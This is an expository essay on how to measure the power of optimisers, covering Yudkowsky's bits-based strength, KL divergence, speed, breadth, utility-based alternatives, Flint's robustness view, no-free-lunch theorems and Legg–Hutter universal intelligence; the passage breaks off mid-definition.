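# Measuring the Power of Optimisers: Strength, Speed and Breadth in Evolution, Animals, People and Machines

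## What an optimiser is, and three ways to measure it

An optimiser is any process that brings about good outcomes, by some ranking, far more often than chance would. It need not have a mind. Writers on artificial intelligence and the theory of agency find the notion useful because they can compare evolution, an animal and a computer program on one scale without first settling whether any of them thinks.

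A beaver fells saplings, drags them into a stream and packs the gaps with mud until a pond forms. An engineer who wants the same pond surveys the valley, calculates the load of the water and draws the dam before construction starts. Natural selection works over a longer time and without a plan. Animals differ by inherited accident, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. After enough generations, the result is an animal with chisel-like teeth that builds dams. Branches drifting down a river at random will hardly ever form a watertight wall, and atoms shaken in a box will not form a beaver. The beaver, the engineer and natural selection each produce a result that is very unlikely to arise by chance, and unlikely in a particular direction.

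Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, illustrates the point with a Toyota Corolla in his essay *Optimization* (2008). The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange that many atoms would give a vehicle of any kind, let alone one as good. A few arrangements would be faster or safer, so the Corolla is optimised without being optimal. Yudkowsky also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the notion of an optimiser is useful when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would find it far easier to predict that the program will win than to predict any of its moves. But normally the only way to know where the balls will stop after a billiard shot is to work through the collisions.

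### The ordering and the baseline

Measuring an optimiser's power requires two things. The first is an ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better by which an observer judges the optimiser. Ties are allowed. The ranking need not state how much better one outcome is than another, and nobody needs to have it in mind. For the beaver, deeper ponds might rank above shallower ones; for natural selection, the usual choice is to rank inherited variants by how many descendants they leave. The ranking must not contain cycles. Yudkowsky notes that in evolution one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and a population repeating that cycle is not optimising anything.

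Choosing the preference ordering after seeing the outcome can make a random process look like a strong optimiser. For example, a coin flipped thirty times would count as one if the resulting string were declared the best of all possible strings. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) rules this out by accepting an ordering only if describing it, along with the optimiser's strength, shortens the description of later observations. The thirty-flip string fails this test because the invented preference does not help predict the thirty-first flip. A coin that always lands heads also fails, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as "it wants to land heads".

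The second ingredient is the baseline, which is the probability of each outcome if the optimiser were absent. The crudest baseline counts every possible outcome as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) instead uses a default distribution, which is one's beliefs about what will happen if nobody acts, or if the agent takes some standard action. Storms sometimes jam a stream with fallen timber, so a rough dam in wooded country is less surprising than the same dam on a bare moor, and the beaver deserves less credit for it. Alex Altair makes a similar point in *The optimization toolbox* (2023). Some systems drift up or down the ordering by themselves, so comparing the states before and after can credit an optimiser with a change that would have happened anyway. The outcome should instead be compared with what would have happened without the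 optimiser.

It is not always clear what "otherwise" means, such as whether one should imagine the world with the optimiser's matter removed, and Altair admits to being stuck on this in the earlier *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012). In practice people often adopt a baseline without noticing, and *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the most common way this happens. Solutions that come to a human at once feel probable, so a machine that finds them gets no credit, even where a snail or a chimpanzee would never find them. The baseline is then what an adult human can do without effort, and a program can do much better than random noise and still look stupid by comparison.

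Formal work uses the same two elements. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimiser as an operation on probability distributions. At zero power it leaves the starting distribution unchanged, and as its power grows it concentrates more of the probability on the highest-ranked states. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour, then subtracts the score for uniform guessing. The difference reflects how unlikely the performance is to be an accident.

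### Strength: how unlikely the result was

With an ordering and a baseline in hand, Yudkowsky's measure takes one line. Let x be the outcome that the optimiser achieved, and let P be the baseline. Then

strength of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

and the unit is the bit. Each extra bit means that the baseline would do this well half as often. (Yudkowsky's own name for the quantity is "optimization power", a phrase that has since acquired a second meaning.)

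MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give the simplest worked example. Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely and the optimiser gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least as well by chance is 2/8 = 1/4, and the strength is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The strength would be 3 bits for the best outcome, 1 bit for the fourth best, and 0 for the worst, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. If the probability is one in a million, the strength is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. If it is one in a trillion, the strength is about 40 bits.

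Ties change the calculation slightly. If we toss three fair coins and rank the results by number of heads, three heads has probability 1/8 and scores 3 bits. Two heads scores only 1 bit, because four of the eight possible results have two heads or more. One head scores 0.19 bits.

Taking logarithms keeps very small probabilities manageable. Yudkowsky points out that one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add the scores of independent successes. If an optimiser achieves a 2-bit result on one problem and a 3-bit result on an unrelated one, the probability of doing as well on both by chance is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits.

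A small score is little evidence of optimisation, however, because someone who picks blindly among the eight outcomes will average 1.09 bits from lucky picks. An optimiser consistently scores above that average. For this reason, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define the strength of an *action* as an expectation, the average strength of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

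### KL divergence, and where it agrees with strength

Information theory has an older way to express how far a process has moved things from their baseline. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures in bits how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If P is the baseline and Q is the distribution of outcomes with the optimiser at work, then

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) × log₂ [Q(y) / P(y)]

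where the sum runs over all outcomes y. *Explanations for KL divergence* (2026) reads the formula in terms of surprise, where the surprise of an event is the logarithm of one over its probability. Someone who believes P while the truth is Q will on average be more surprised than someone who knows the truth, and the divergence is the difference. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric, which is why *Relative Entropy and Proximity of Quantum Field Theories* (2014) declines to call it a true distance.

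The divergence formula doesn't use an ordering of outcomes, so it measures how much a process changes the world but not whether the change is an improvement. Suppose a process lands on one of the two worst of the eight outcomes, each half the time. Its divergence from the baseline is 2 bits, the same as if it had landed on one of the two best. Its strength is 0 bits when it lands on the worst outcome and 0.19 bits when it lands on the second worst.

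The two measures do meet in one important case. Suppose a process does nothing except rule out every outcome worse than x, and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest alone. Write A for the set of outcomes at least as good as x. Inside A the process has scaled every probability up by the same factor, 1/P(A), so that they again sum to one; outside A every probability is now zero. The ratio Q(y)/P(y) is therefore 1/P(A) for every outcome that can still happen, its logarithm is the same each time, and the weighted sum comes to

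D(Q‖P) = log₂ [1 / P(A)] = −log₂ P(A)

which is the strength of x. With eight equal outcomes and a process that keeps the top two at one half each, both measures give 2 bits.

Most optimisers are more selective than that. One that hits the second-best outcome every time has a divergence of 3 bits, because it has narrowed eight possibilities to one, but the strength of its result is still 2. The extra bit comes from choosing between two outcomes that were both good enough. In general, if a process never does worse than x, its divergence equals the strength of x plus its divergence from the "rule out everything worse" process above. Since the second term cannot be negative, the strength of x is the smallest divergence that could guarantee a result at least as good as x. Any divergence beyond that minimum adds nothing to the guarantee.

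Evidence accumulates quickly over repeated runs. A single result in the top two of eight is unremarkable, because the baseline achieves it a quarter of the time. But the probability that the baseline achieves it in ten out of ten independent runs is (1/4)^10, a little under one in a million.

### Speed and efficiency

Strength describes a result but leaves out the time and resources used to reach it. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* pointed out that if we ignore these, the best optimiser is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best one.

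Speed is the number of bits gained per unit of time, per generation or per trial. Efficiency is the number of bits gained per unit of a resource used, such as energy, computation or offspring lost. An invented example shows why the unit has to be stated. A computer and an engineer each look for a design so good that only one in 2^20 (about a million) would match it. The computer tries a million random designs a second until it finds one that good. The engineer runs one test an hour, and each test eliminates half of the remaining designs. Both use about 100 watts, which is roughly the power a human body uses.

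| | Computer, random draws | Engineer, halving tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of result | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Trials needed | about 1,000,000 on average | 20 |
| Speed per trial | 0.00002 bits | 1 bit |
| Time needed | about 1 second | 20 hours |
| Speed per hour of work | about 70,000 bits | 1 bit |
| Energy used | about 100 joules | about 7 million joules |

The engineer is some fifty thousand times faster when speed is measured per trial, but the computer is well ahead when it is measured by time or energy used. The choice of unit also matters for natural selection, since a generation lasts minutes in some bacteria and decades in elephants.

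The speeds in the table also hold only for a 20-bit target. With random draws, each further bit doubles the work, so the computer would need nearly two weeks to reach 40 bits and about 36,500 years to reach 60. The engineer would reach 60 bits in 60 hours if the halving tests kept working. Speed on an easy part of a problem is therefore a poor guide to speed on a harder part, which depends heavily on whether the optimiser can discard many candidates at once or must try them one by one.

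The word "power" has caused confusion. In physics, power is energy per unit of time. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary from a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, therefore reserves "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time and lists bits as a separate quantity. In an early comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Tim Tyler complained that a metric that ignores the number of trials would be better named a "factor". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term differently again in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), the book comes closest to a definition when it relates optimisation power to a rate of change and to "recalcitrance", a system's resistance to being improved; the post finds this circular. Here strength always means bits, speed always means bits per unit of time, generation or trial, and "power"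 appears only where an author uses it.

### Breadth, and a definition of intelligence

Yudkowsky ends his remarks on the measure by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Optimization" has the same meaning here as before. An intelligent thing gets results that rank high and that chance would rarely match, and it need not be conscious or made of cells.

The adjective "efficient" addresses an objection that the economist Robin Hanson raised under the same essay, that wealth and political power also let people achieve unlikely things. A rich landowner can have a dam built without knowing anything about dams. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky therefore divides strength by the resources used. He borrows the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's view that programmers should count lines of code as spent, not produced. A machine's bigger memory or faster processor likewise counts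 as a resource used. By this standard Yudkowsky rates evolution as stupid compared with human engineers, who cannot yet build a butterfly but use vastly less time and material for what they do build. Including resource use in the ordering, so that a dam built with fewer resources outranks one built with more, would have much the same effect. But dividing keeps strength and resource use separate, which is more useful for comparing optimisers that use quite different resources.

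"Cross-domain" brings in breadth, the range of kinds of problem on which an optimiser gains bits. A domain is a class of problems that share objects, rules and useful knowledge, such as chess or damming streams. Deep Blue was better at chess than nearly every human but could not dam a stream, and the reverse is true of a beaver. In a 2008 reply to a reader, Yudkowsky named breadth as part of what separates human intelligence and natural selection from most animals and from the AI programs of the time. He compared candle-makers with people who drill for geothermal heat to light their homes. Both produce light, but the drillers use parts of nature that the candle-makers did not know existed.

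Natural selection therefore has breadth without efficiency, Deep Blue had strength without breadth, and exhaustive search can be arbitrarily strong given enough computation. The definition requires strength, breadth and efficiency together, but it sets no threshold and gives no rule for weighing a loss in one against a gain in another.

That gap causes trouble as soon as one tries to reduce breadth to a single number. Imagine two optimisers tested in three domains.

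| | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 20 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 6.7 bits |
| Generalist | 8 bits | 7 bits | 6 bits | 7 bits |

The specialist and the generalist have nearly the same average score, but they perform very differently in each domain. In domain A, chance would match the specialist's results once in a million tries and the generalist's once in 256. In B and C, the specialist's results are at the bottom of the ordering. The specialist is clearly the better choice for someone whose problems all come from A. Someone who might face B or C has reason to look at the weakest score, which is 0 for the specialist and 6 for the generalist.

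Now suppose that the next problem comes from a fourth domain and is unfamiliar to both optimisers, meaning that neither their design nor their past experience supplies a ready answer. The average is then nearly useless for predicting how well either will do. All of the specialist's 6.7 bits come from one domain, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that excellence at one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad capacities beyond it. (It also argues that odd errors do not by themselves disprove high general intelligence.) The generalist gained bits in all three domains tested, which is some evidence that it will gain a few in the fourth. How strong that evidence is depends on how the generalist gained those bits, which can't be worked out from the scores. If it used one method for all three kinds of problem, the method may carry over. If it used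 a separate trick for each, it may be as helpless in the fourth domain as the specialist was in B and C.

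## Where counting in bits gives doubtful answers

Yudkowsky's formula calculates a single score from an ordering of outcomes and a baseline, and readers soon found cases where the score looks wrong. Some of their objections are about effort or intelligence, which strength doesn't measure. Objections about where the baseline comes from and how much better one outcome is than another are harder to answer.

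### Easy tasks with enormous scores

One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the task of outputting ten million identical bits with that of outputting ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as a sound file. Only two strings of identical bits exist, all zeros and all ones, so success has a strength of −log₂(2 / 2^10,000,000) = 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings are pleasant songs, and each doubling in the number of acceptable answers takes one bit off the score. The song therefore scores lower, even though a beginner can produce the identical bits with one line of code.

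Yudkowsky replied that the score measures how improbable a result is, not how difficult or impressive it is. The identical bits seem trivial because a person immediately sees a very short program that prints them. Someone who could only submit random strings and hear "yes" or "no" would find a song sooner than the identical bits. Yudkowsky thinks a measure of impressiveness would have to describe how humans search, and should build on the simpler measure of improbability. He added that it is more natural to talk about optimisation over many problems than over one, because stating the goal of a single problem may take about as long as stating the answer.

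Another reader described two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. Walking uphill always reaches the top of the single hill, but where there are many hills it can end on a minor peak. If the highest summits are equally rare points in their landscapes, reaching either one counts as the same number of bits. Yudkowsky classed this too as a question about effort, since a landscape that is hard for one method of search may be easy for another. A later commenter distinguished "power", which an onlooker can judge from results alone, from "effort", which depends on the method of search and the resources it uses.

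These replies are consistent, but they mean a high score doesn't show that a problem was hard. The score can also grow without the problem changing. Suppose the task is to find the shortest program that prints the human genome, and the baseline treats all programs below some maximum size as equally likely. Raising the maximum from one gigabyte to ten adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same answer, because it adds a vast number of long, useless programs to the comparison.

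A commenter suggested using a Solomonoff prior, a baseline that gives more probability to strings that short programs can produce. This largely removes the genome problem, since very long programs get almost no weight. It also reduces the strength of the identical bits from ten million bits to a few hundred at most, because a program of about forty characters can print ten million zeros. This result agrees better with intuition, though one still has to choose the programming language.

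### Small scores, lucky scores and repeated scores

The opposite complaint involves a machine whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. The machine vaporises the coin, then surrounds the Sun with solar collectors to power an endless search for signs that it was tricked. A fair coin would have avoided heads half the time anyway, so the machine scores about one bit. (Slightly less, in fact, since nobody might have flipped the coin.)

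Anyone can gain at most one bit here, because the ordering has only two ranks and half of the baseline is already in the better one. The KL divergence, which ignores the ordering, reflects the damage to the solar system, and the near-zero efficiency reflects the waste. But strength also barely increases with reliability. Reducing the chance of heads from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises the expected strength only from 0.99 bits to just under 1.

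In another example, a fool learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far less likely things than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Unlike Hanson's rich and powerful people, he has no status or force, only knowledge that suggests actions Einstein wouldn't think of. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence deals with most of this problem, because it requires success across domains with a reasonable use of resources. The password only helps with problems that money can solve, and we can count it as a resource. It is less clear how large a resource it should count as. A chess player's memorised openings are also knowledge that someone else could have given them, yet most people would count those openings as part of the player's skill.

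Conversely, a brilliant program that can sense the world but not act on it scores zero. Strength therefore describes an optimiser in a particular situation, with the access and information it has there.

Repetition can also raise the score without the optimiser becoming any stronger. Suppose a robot always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states. Solving it once scores 3 bits, and solving it twice scores 6, because independent scores add. The reader who raised this problem suggested dividing the total by the number of attempts, which brings the score back to 3. The total still measures how much optimisation the robot has done so far, but the average comes closer to describing the robot itself.

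Even the average is only an estimate. Suppose a less consistent robot leaves the puzzle in the best state once and in the second-best state twice. Its three attempts score 3, 2 and 2 bits, an average of 2.33. But if it reaches the best state 9,999 times in 10,000 in the long run, its expected strength is almost 3 bits and those three attempts were very unlucky.

Credit for repeated successes depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimiser. *Measuring Optimization Power* uses Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers did their work once, and people tend to rate all its victories together as no more impressive than writing the program. The program, however, has to find good moves again in every game. One can count the programmers' optimisation or the program's, but adding the two would count the same success twice.

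### Whose baseline?

Garrett Baker objected in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that strength seems to depend on what the observer knows. Someone who writes a search program and fully understands it can predict where it will end up, so its success no longer surprises them. But it would be odd if the program stopped being an optimiser for that reason.

Altair replied that the relevant surprise is hypothetical, meaning how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present. An optimiser's success is unsurprising to someone who has already taken the optimiser into account, but that doesn't change the score. Baker was not satisfied, and compared the idea to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predicts the world. Altair answered that strength measures optimisation without defining it, much as length measures an object without defining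 what an object is. He defines optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering.

A further comment gave the example of a tidying robot whose owner thinks a room would have only a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without it. If the robot tidies the room, its strength is log₂ 2048 = 11 bits. Watching the robot closely or reading its code doesn't change this score, but learning more about the room can. If the owner finds out that a cleaner was due that day, the probability of a tidy room without the robot might rise to 1/2, which would reduce the robot's strength to 1 bit. The better-informed owner is right to give the robot less credit. Better information can also raise the score, for example if the owner learns that a party was planned.

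The same commenter suggested making the baseline less personal by running a controlled experiment. An experimenter sets up the messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and compares the results. This works well for robots and game programs, where the experimenter can repeat the conditions, but it is much harder for natural selection on Earth, which happened once.

Without an experiment, someone has to decide what the world would be like without the optimiser. Altair got stuck on this question in 2012, and another critic in that discussion thought that answering it was most of the work of measuring an optimiser. For example, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport expects to get there whichever way the friend turns. The passenger's beliefs therefore don't give the natural baseline, in which the car turns at random at each junction. To get that baseline, one must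 forget that the driver has a goal while remembering the streets and the car, and nobody has given a general rule for doing that.

A high score is not always good evidence that an optimiser was present. *Measuring Optimization Power* treats it as strong evidence, but a commenter pointed out that this depends on how likely the result would be with an optimiser, as well as how likely it would be by chance. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

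### Ranks and utilities

An ordering ignores the size of the gaps between outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and an optimiser gets the middle one. Its strength is log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits, whether the middle outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think the optimiser should score higher in the first case.

Utilities are numbers that record such gaps, and they matter when someone has to choose between gambles. In an example from Altair, five outcomes are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One gamble gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone isn't enough to determine which gamble is better. If the utilities are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles average 2.4, so a slight change in the spacing can make either one better. Altair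 thinks only agents, which choose between uncertain results, need utilities. Natural selection produces variants, some of which die, without comparing gambles, so he prefers to define optimisation by orderings alone.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers how to combine the ranks of a state at successive moments when a process lasts a long time. The ranks can't be averaged, because the gaps between them have no size. The observer can only pick out a particular rank, such as the worst or the median, and has to make the further decision of which one to use.

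Utilities have no natural unit or zero. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising average utility. But multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves those choices unchanged, just as the same temperatures can be recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A measure of optimisation should therefore give the same result whichever unit and zero are chosen.

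MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to avoid this by measuring each utility from the worst possible outcome. Under the baseline, some average amount of utility above that minimum is expected. Their score for an outcome x is

−log₂ (the share of that amount that comes from outcomes at least as good as x)

Changing the unit or the zero of the utility scale doesn't affect this share. But the worst outcome has a large effect even if it never happens, so adding an outcome with probability zero and a very low utility changes the score of every other outcome. The table applies the formula to three equally likely outcomes, then adds an impossible fourth with utility −1,000.

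| Utilities (worst, middle, best) | Score for middle | Score for best |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 9, 10 | 0 bits | 0.93 bits |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 0, 9, 10, with the impossible outcome | 0.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 0, 1, 10, with the impossible outcome | 0.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

By the formula as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe it, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original strength as an imaginary disaster gets worse. That strength is 0.58 bits for the middle outcome and 1.58 for the best, whereas they say the disaster can make the score arbitrarily low. They are right that the measure is fragile, but the problem is that the utilities stop affecting the score. The formula also fails on the case that motivated it. The middle of three outcomes scores 0 bits however good it is, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

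Some commenters proposed not using bits at all. One could instead measure how many standard deviations an optimiser's utility lies above the baseline average, or what fraction of the distance from that average to the maximum it has covered. Neither measure depends on the unit or zero point chosen for utility, but the second works only if utility has a maximum.

### Wentworth: utility as description length

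Bits can enter by a different route. John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, starts from the fact that efficient codes give short labels to common things. Morse code uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". In an ideal code, an outcome with probability p has a label of log₂(1/p) bits. Wentworth takes a set of utilities u and builds an imaginary distribution M in which better outcomes are more probable. In base 2, it is

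M(x) = 2^(α × u(x)) / Z

where α is any positive number and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. The label for x then has length log₂ Z − α × u(x), so each extra unit of utility shortens it by α bits. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and α = 1, the labels are about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits long. Maximising average utility is therefore the same as minimising average label length. For someone who wants a house, M makes houses likely and heaps of timber unlikely, and builders shorten the description of the site by turning timber into a house.

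The average label length also splits into two parts. If Q is the distribution of outcomes that the optimiser brings about, then

average label length = entropy of Q + D(Q‖M)

Entropy measures how unpredictable Q is, and D is again the KL divergence. So an optimiser can shorten descriptions by making the world more predictable or by making it match M more closely. MacDermott later noted that the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses essentially the same quantity in his theory of how brains choose actions.

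α is arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by ten, the preferences stay the same but each improvement saves ten times as many bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the extra bits are just units of utility under a different name. I think Wentworth's result is useful for explaining what a utility function means, but it doesn't set the scale of utility.

A critic in the discussion below Wentworth's post raised effort again, imagining a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks to put in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another in the top row. Each wants one of about 17 trillion arrangements, which is 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more work. Wentworth answered that energy matters because people could use it elsewhere, so a description that included the rest of the world would also account for the energy used to lift the rocks.

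The critic doubted that the calculation would give the right answer. A robot might use the same energy to set either one huge die or a thousand small dice to chosen faces. If only the top faces matter, setting the huge die counts as about 2.6 bits and setting the small dice as about 2,585. Wentworth answers by considering what the energy could have done elsewhere, but gives no reason to expect equal effort to produce equal numbers of bits.

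### What the 2023 impossibility result rules out

In August 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel approached the problem from the other end. They listed properties that a utility-based measure should have, then asked which measures have them all. Six of the properties are precise:

- A small change in the probabilities or utilities never makes the score jump.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't change the score.
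- Adding the same number to all the utilities doesn't change it either.
- An action that leaves average utility at its baseline level scores zero.
- An action with higher average utility always scores higher.
- Choosing between two actions at random earns the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

They also wanted the measure to reveal something hard to see from the utilities themselves, and to avoid strange behaviour such as sensitivity to an impossible outcome.

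The six precise conditions leave very little room. By the last one, an action's score must be an average of scores attached to individual outcomes. Those outcome scores have to rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do, because higher average utility must mean a higher score. But two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in unit and zero, and the zero has to be the baseline's average utility. What remains is

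score = (average utility with the action − average utility under the baseline) / unit

where the unit could be the gap between two chosen outcomes. This is ordinary expected utility on a new scale, which the authors find uninteresting. They call the result moderately strong evidence that nothing satisfies the whole list. It isn't a complete proof, since the unit can depend on the baseline and the utilities, and some clever choice might still turn out to be informative.

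Yudkowsky's strength fails three of the six conditions. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that always gets the middle outcome has an average utility of 3 and a strength of 0.58 bits. An action that gets the worst or the best outcome, each half the time, has a lower average utility of 2 but a higher expected strength of 0.79 bits. Strength also jumps when a worse outcome improves until it ties with the one achieved, and its average is positive even under blind chance. Altair's 2012 proposal, which divides the gain in average utility by the size of that average, fails in a different way, because it changes when the zero of the utility scale moves.

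One way out is to give up the rule about random choices. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel credit Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematics of agents, with a proposal that does this. It measures the least one would have to disturb the baseline to do as well on average as the action did:

score = the smallest D(P‖R), over every distribution R with average utility at least as high as the action's

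Here P is the baseline. Any disturbance beyond the minimum adds nothing to the score. If the action makes things worse than the baseline, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would repair the loss.

Under the proposal's formula, which puts the baseline first, the coin-stopping machine scores 2.3 bits if it reduces the chance of heads to 1%, 9 bits if it reduces it to one in a million, and infinitely many if it reduces it to zero. Garrabrant's measure therefore rewards reliability, which strength does not, but it gives no finite score to a perfect success. Reversing the order of P and R would bring back a maximum of one bit. Without the rule about random choices, individual outcomes also no longer have scores from which to build up the score of an action.

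A reader questioned the list of conditions. If the aim is to maximise income and an ordinary job pays better than armed robbery, the conditions require the job to score higher, although getting away with a robbery may be much harder. The reply was that one might want to credit only useful optimisation, and a difficult way to earn less isn't very useful. Both positions seem reasonable to me, but they call for different measures. The authors also allow that utility may already be the right quantity, or that Altair may be right to use orderings alone.

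### Flint: recovery from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, its "basin of attraction", into a much smaller target set, and continues to do so despite interference along the way. This definition depends on whether the system still reaches its target when disturbed, rather than on how improbable the result is.

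His simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce its error. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it takes a different path but still arrives at 1.414. Similarly, if a prankster knocks down a wall overnight, a team of builders will put it up again. Billiard balls don't recover in this way, since moving one while the others are rolling changes where they all stop. Neither does a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push.

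Systems differ in how well they recover from disturbances. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many starting points, but a fence across the slope stops it. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because it can lift the ball over the fence. But the robot also introduces weaknesses, since changing a few of its memory cells could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Flint therefore asks how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from, and how large they can be.

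This approach needs no baseline of what would have happened without the optimiser, and no boundary between the optimiser and the thing it changes. A growing tree has no separate part that does the optimising, and Flint thinks it is a mistake to look for one. The definition also excludes Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a small region, which some definitions would count as optimisation, but if someone moves a drop outside, it does not tend to return.

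Flint's test gives different results for the earlier cases. A program that prints ten million zeros doesn't correct a digit that someone changes after it is printed, so it has almost no robustness despite its huge score in bits. The coin-stopping machine, by contrast, may withstand nearly anything. The fool with the password is stuck as soon as the bank changes it, while a more capable person might find another source of money. Solving the same puzzle twice doesn't make a robot more robust.

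But Flint's account has no common unit like the bit. It isn't obvious how to compare a system that survives many small disturbances with one that survives a few large ones, and someone still has to choose the target and the disturbances to test. A fixed target set also doesn't distinguish a good result from a better one, as an ordering can. Wentworth raised the further difficulty that a program can find the lowest point of a curve in one step, by solving an equation instead of improving a series of guesses. The program plainly optimises, and its answer may be worth many bits, but it has no intermediate guess to disturb.

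## How to measure breadth

Any score for breadth depends on how we divide problems into kinds and how much weight we give each kind. In the earlier example of three domains, the specialist scored 20 bits in domain A and nothing elsewhere, an average of 6.7, while the generalist averaged 7. Suppose we split A into two domains, as one might split chess into openings and endgames, and each optimiser does as well in both halves as it did in A. The specialist now averages 10 bits over four domains and the generalist 7.25, so their ranking reverses even though neither optimiser has changed.

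One could try to avoid such choices by counting every possible problem equally. But then no optimiser has any advantage at all.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that whatever a search algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another. An objective function gives every point in a space a value, and a search method looks up one point at a time, choosing each new point based on the values it has already seen. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the result simply: averaged over all possible objective functions, any two methods that never revisit a point perform equally well. Random search is one such method, so no method beats it on average.

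A small example shows why. Three points in a row, each worth 0 or 1, allow eight possible functions. A method that looks at the left point first finds a 1 immediately in four of them, and so does a method that starts on the right. Choosing the second point cleverly doesn't help either. If the left point is 0, the second look finds a 1 in two of the four remaining functions, whether it checks the middle or the right.

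If we keep only the functions whose values never fall from left to right (000, 001, 011 and 111), starting on the right finds a 1 immediately in three of the four, and starting on the left in only one. These counts are reversed for the other four functions (010, 100, 101 and 110), so neither starting point has an advantage across all eight.

In a large space, nearly all possible functions look like noise. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter has called the no-free-lunch theorem a "myth" with little practical importance, because people want to maximise functions that come up in real problems. Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for the theorem in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All methods do equally well on a finite set of equally likely functions only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that any reshuffling of values among the points gives a function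 in the set. Landscapes don't have this property, because shuffling the heights of every square metre of the Alps would give a field of spikes, not another mountain range. Closed sets are also very rare. With two possible values, 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions are closed when there are three points, and 2,047 of about 10^308 when there are ten.

The theorem therefore allows considerable breadth in a structured world. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, and the same physical laws hold in a stream and a workshop. An optimiser that exploits such regularities can gain bits on many kinds of problem, though it does badly in hypothetical worlds that lack them.

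But the existence of structure doesn't show that a given method uses it. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that anyone who claims a method performs well must defend a particular probability distribution over problems that favours those on which the method does well. Any measure of breadth always depends on a distribution over problems, which someone has to choose.

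### Universal intelligence: simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a distribution that doesn't depend on human interests. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Almost any game or task fits this scheme. In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Always guessing "one" is best with fair coins, but a good player will change strategy if the coins turn out to be biased.

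The measure, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where

- π is the agent, described as a rule that picks an action (or gives odds for each action) from everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ;
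- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, written for a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that fixes the programming language.

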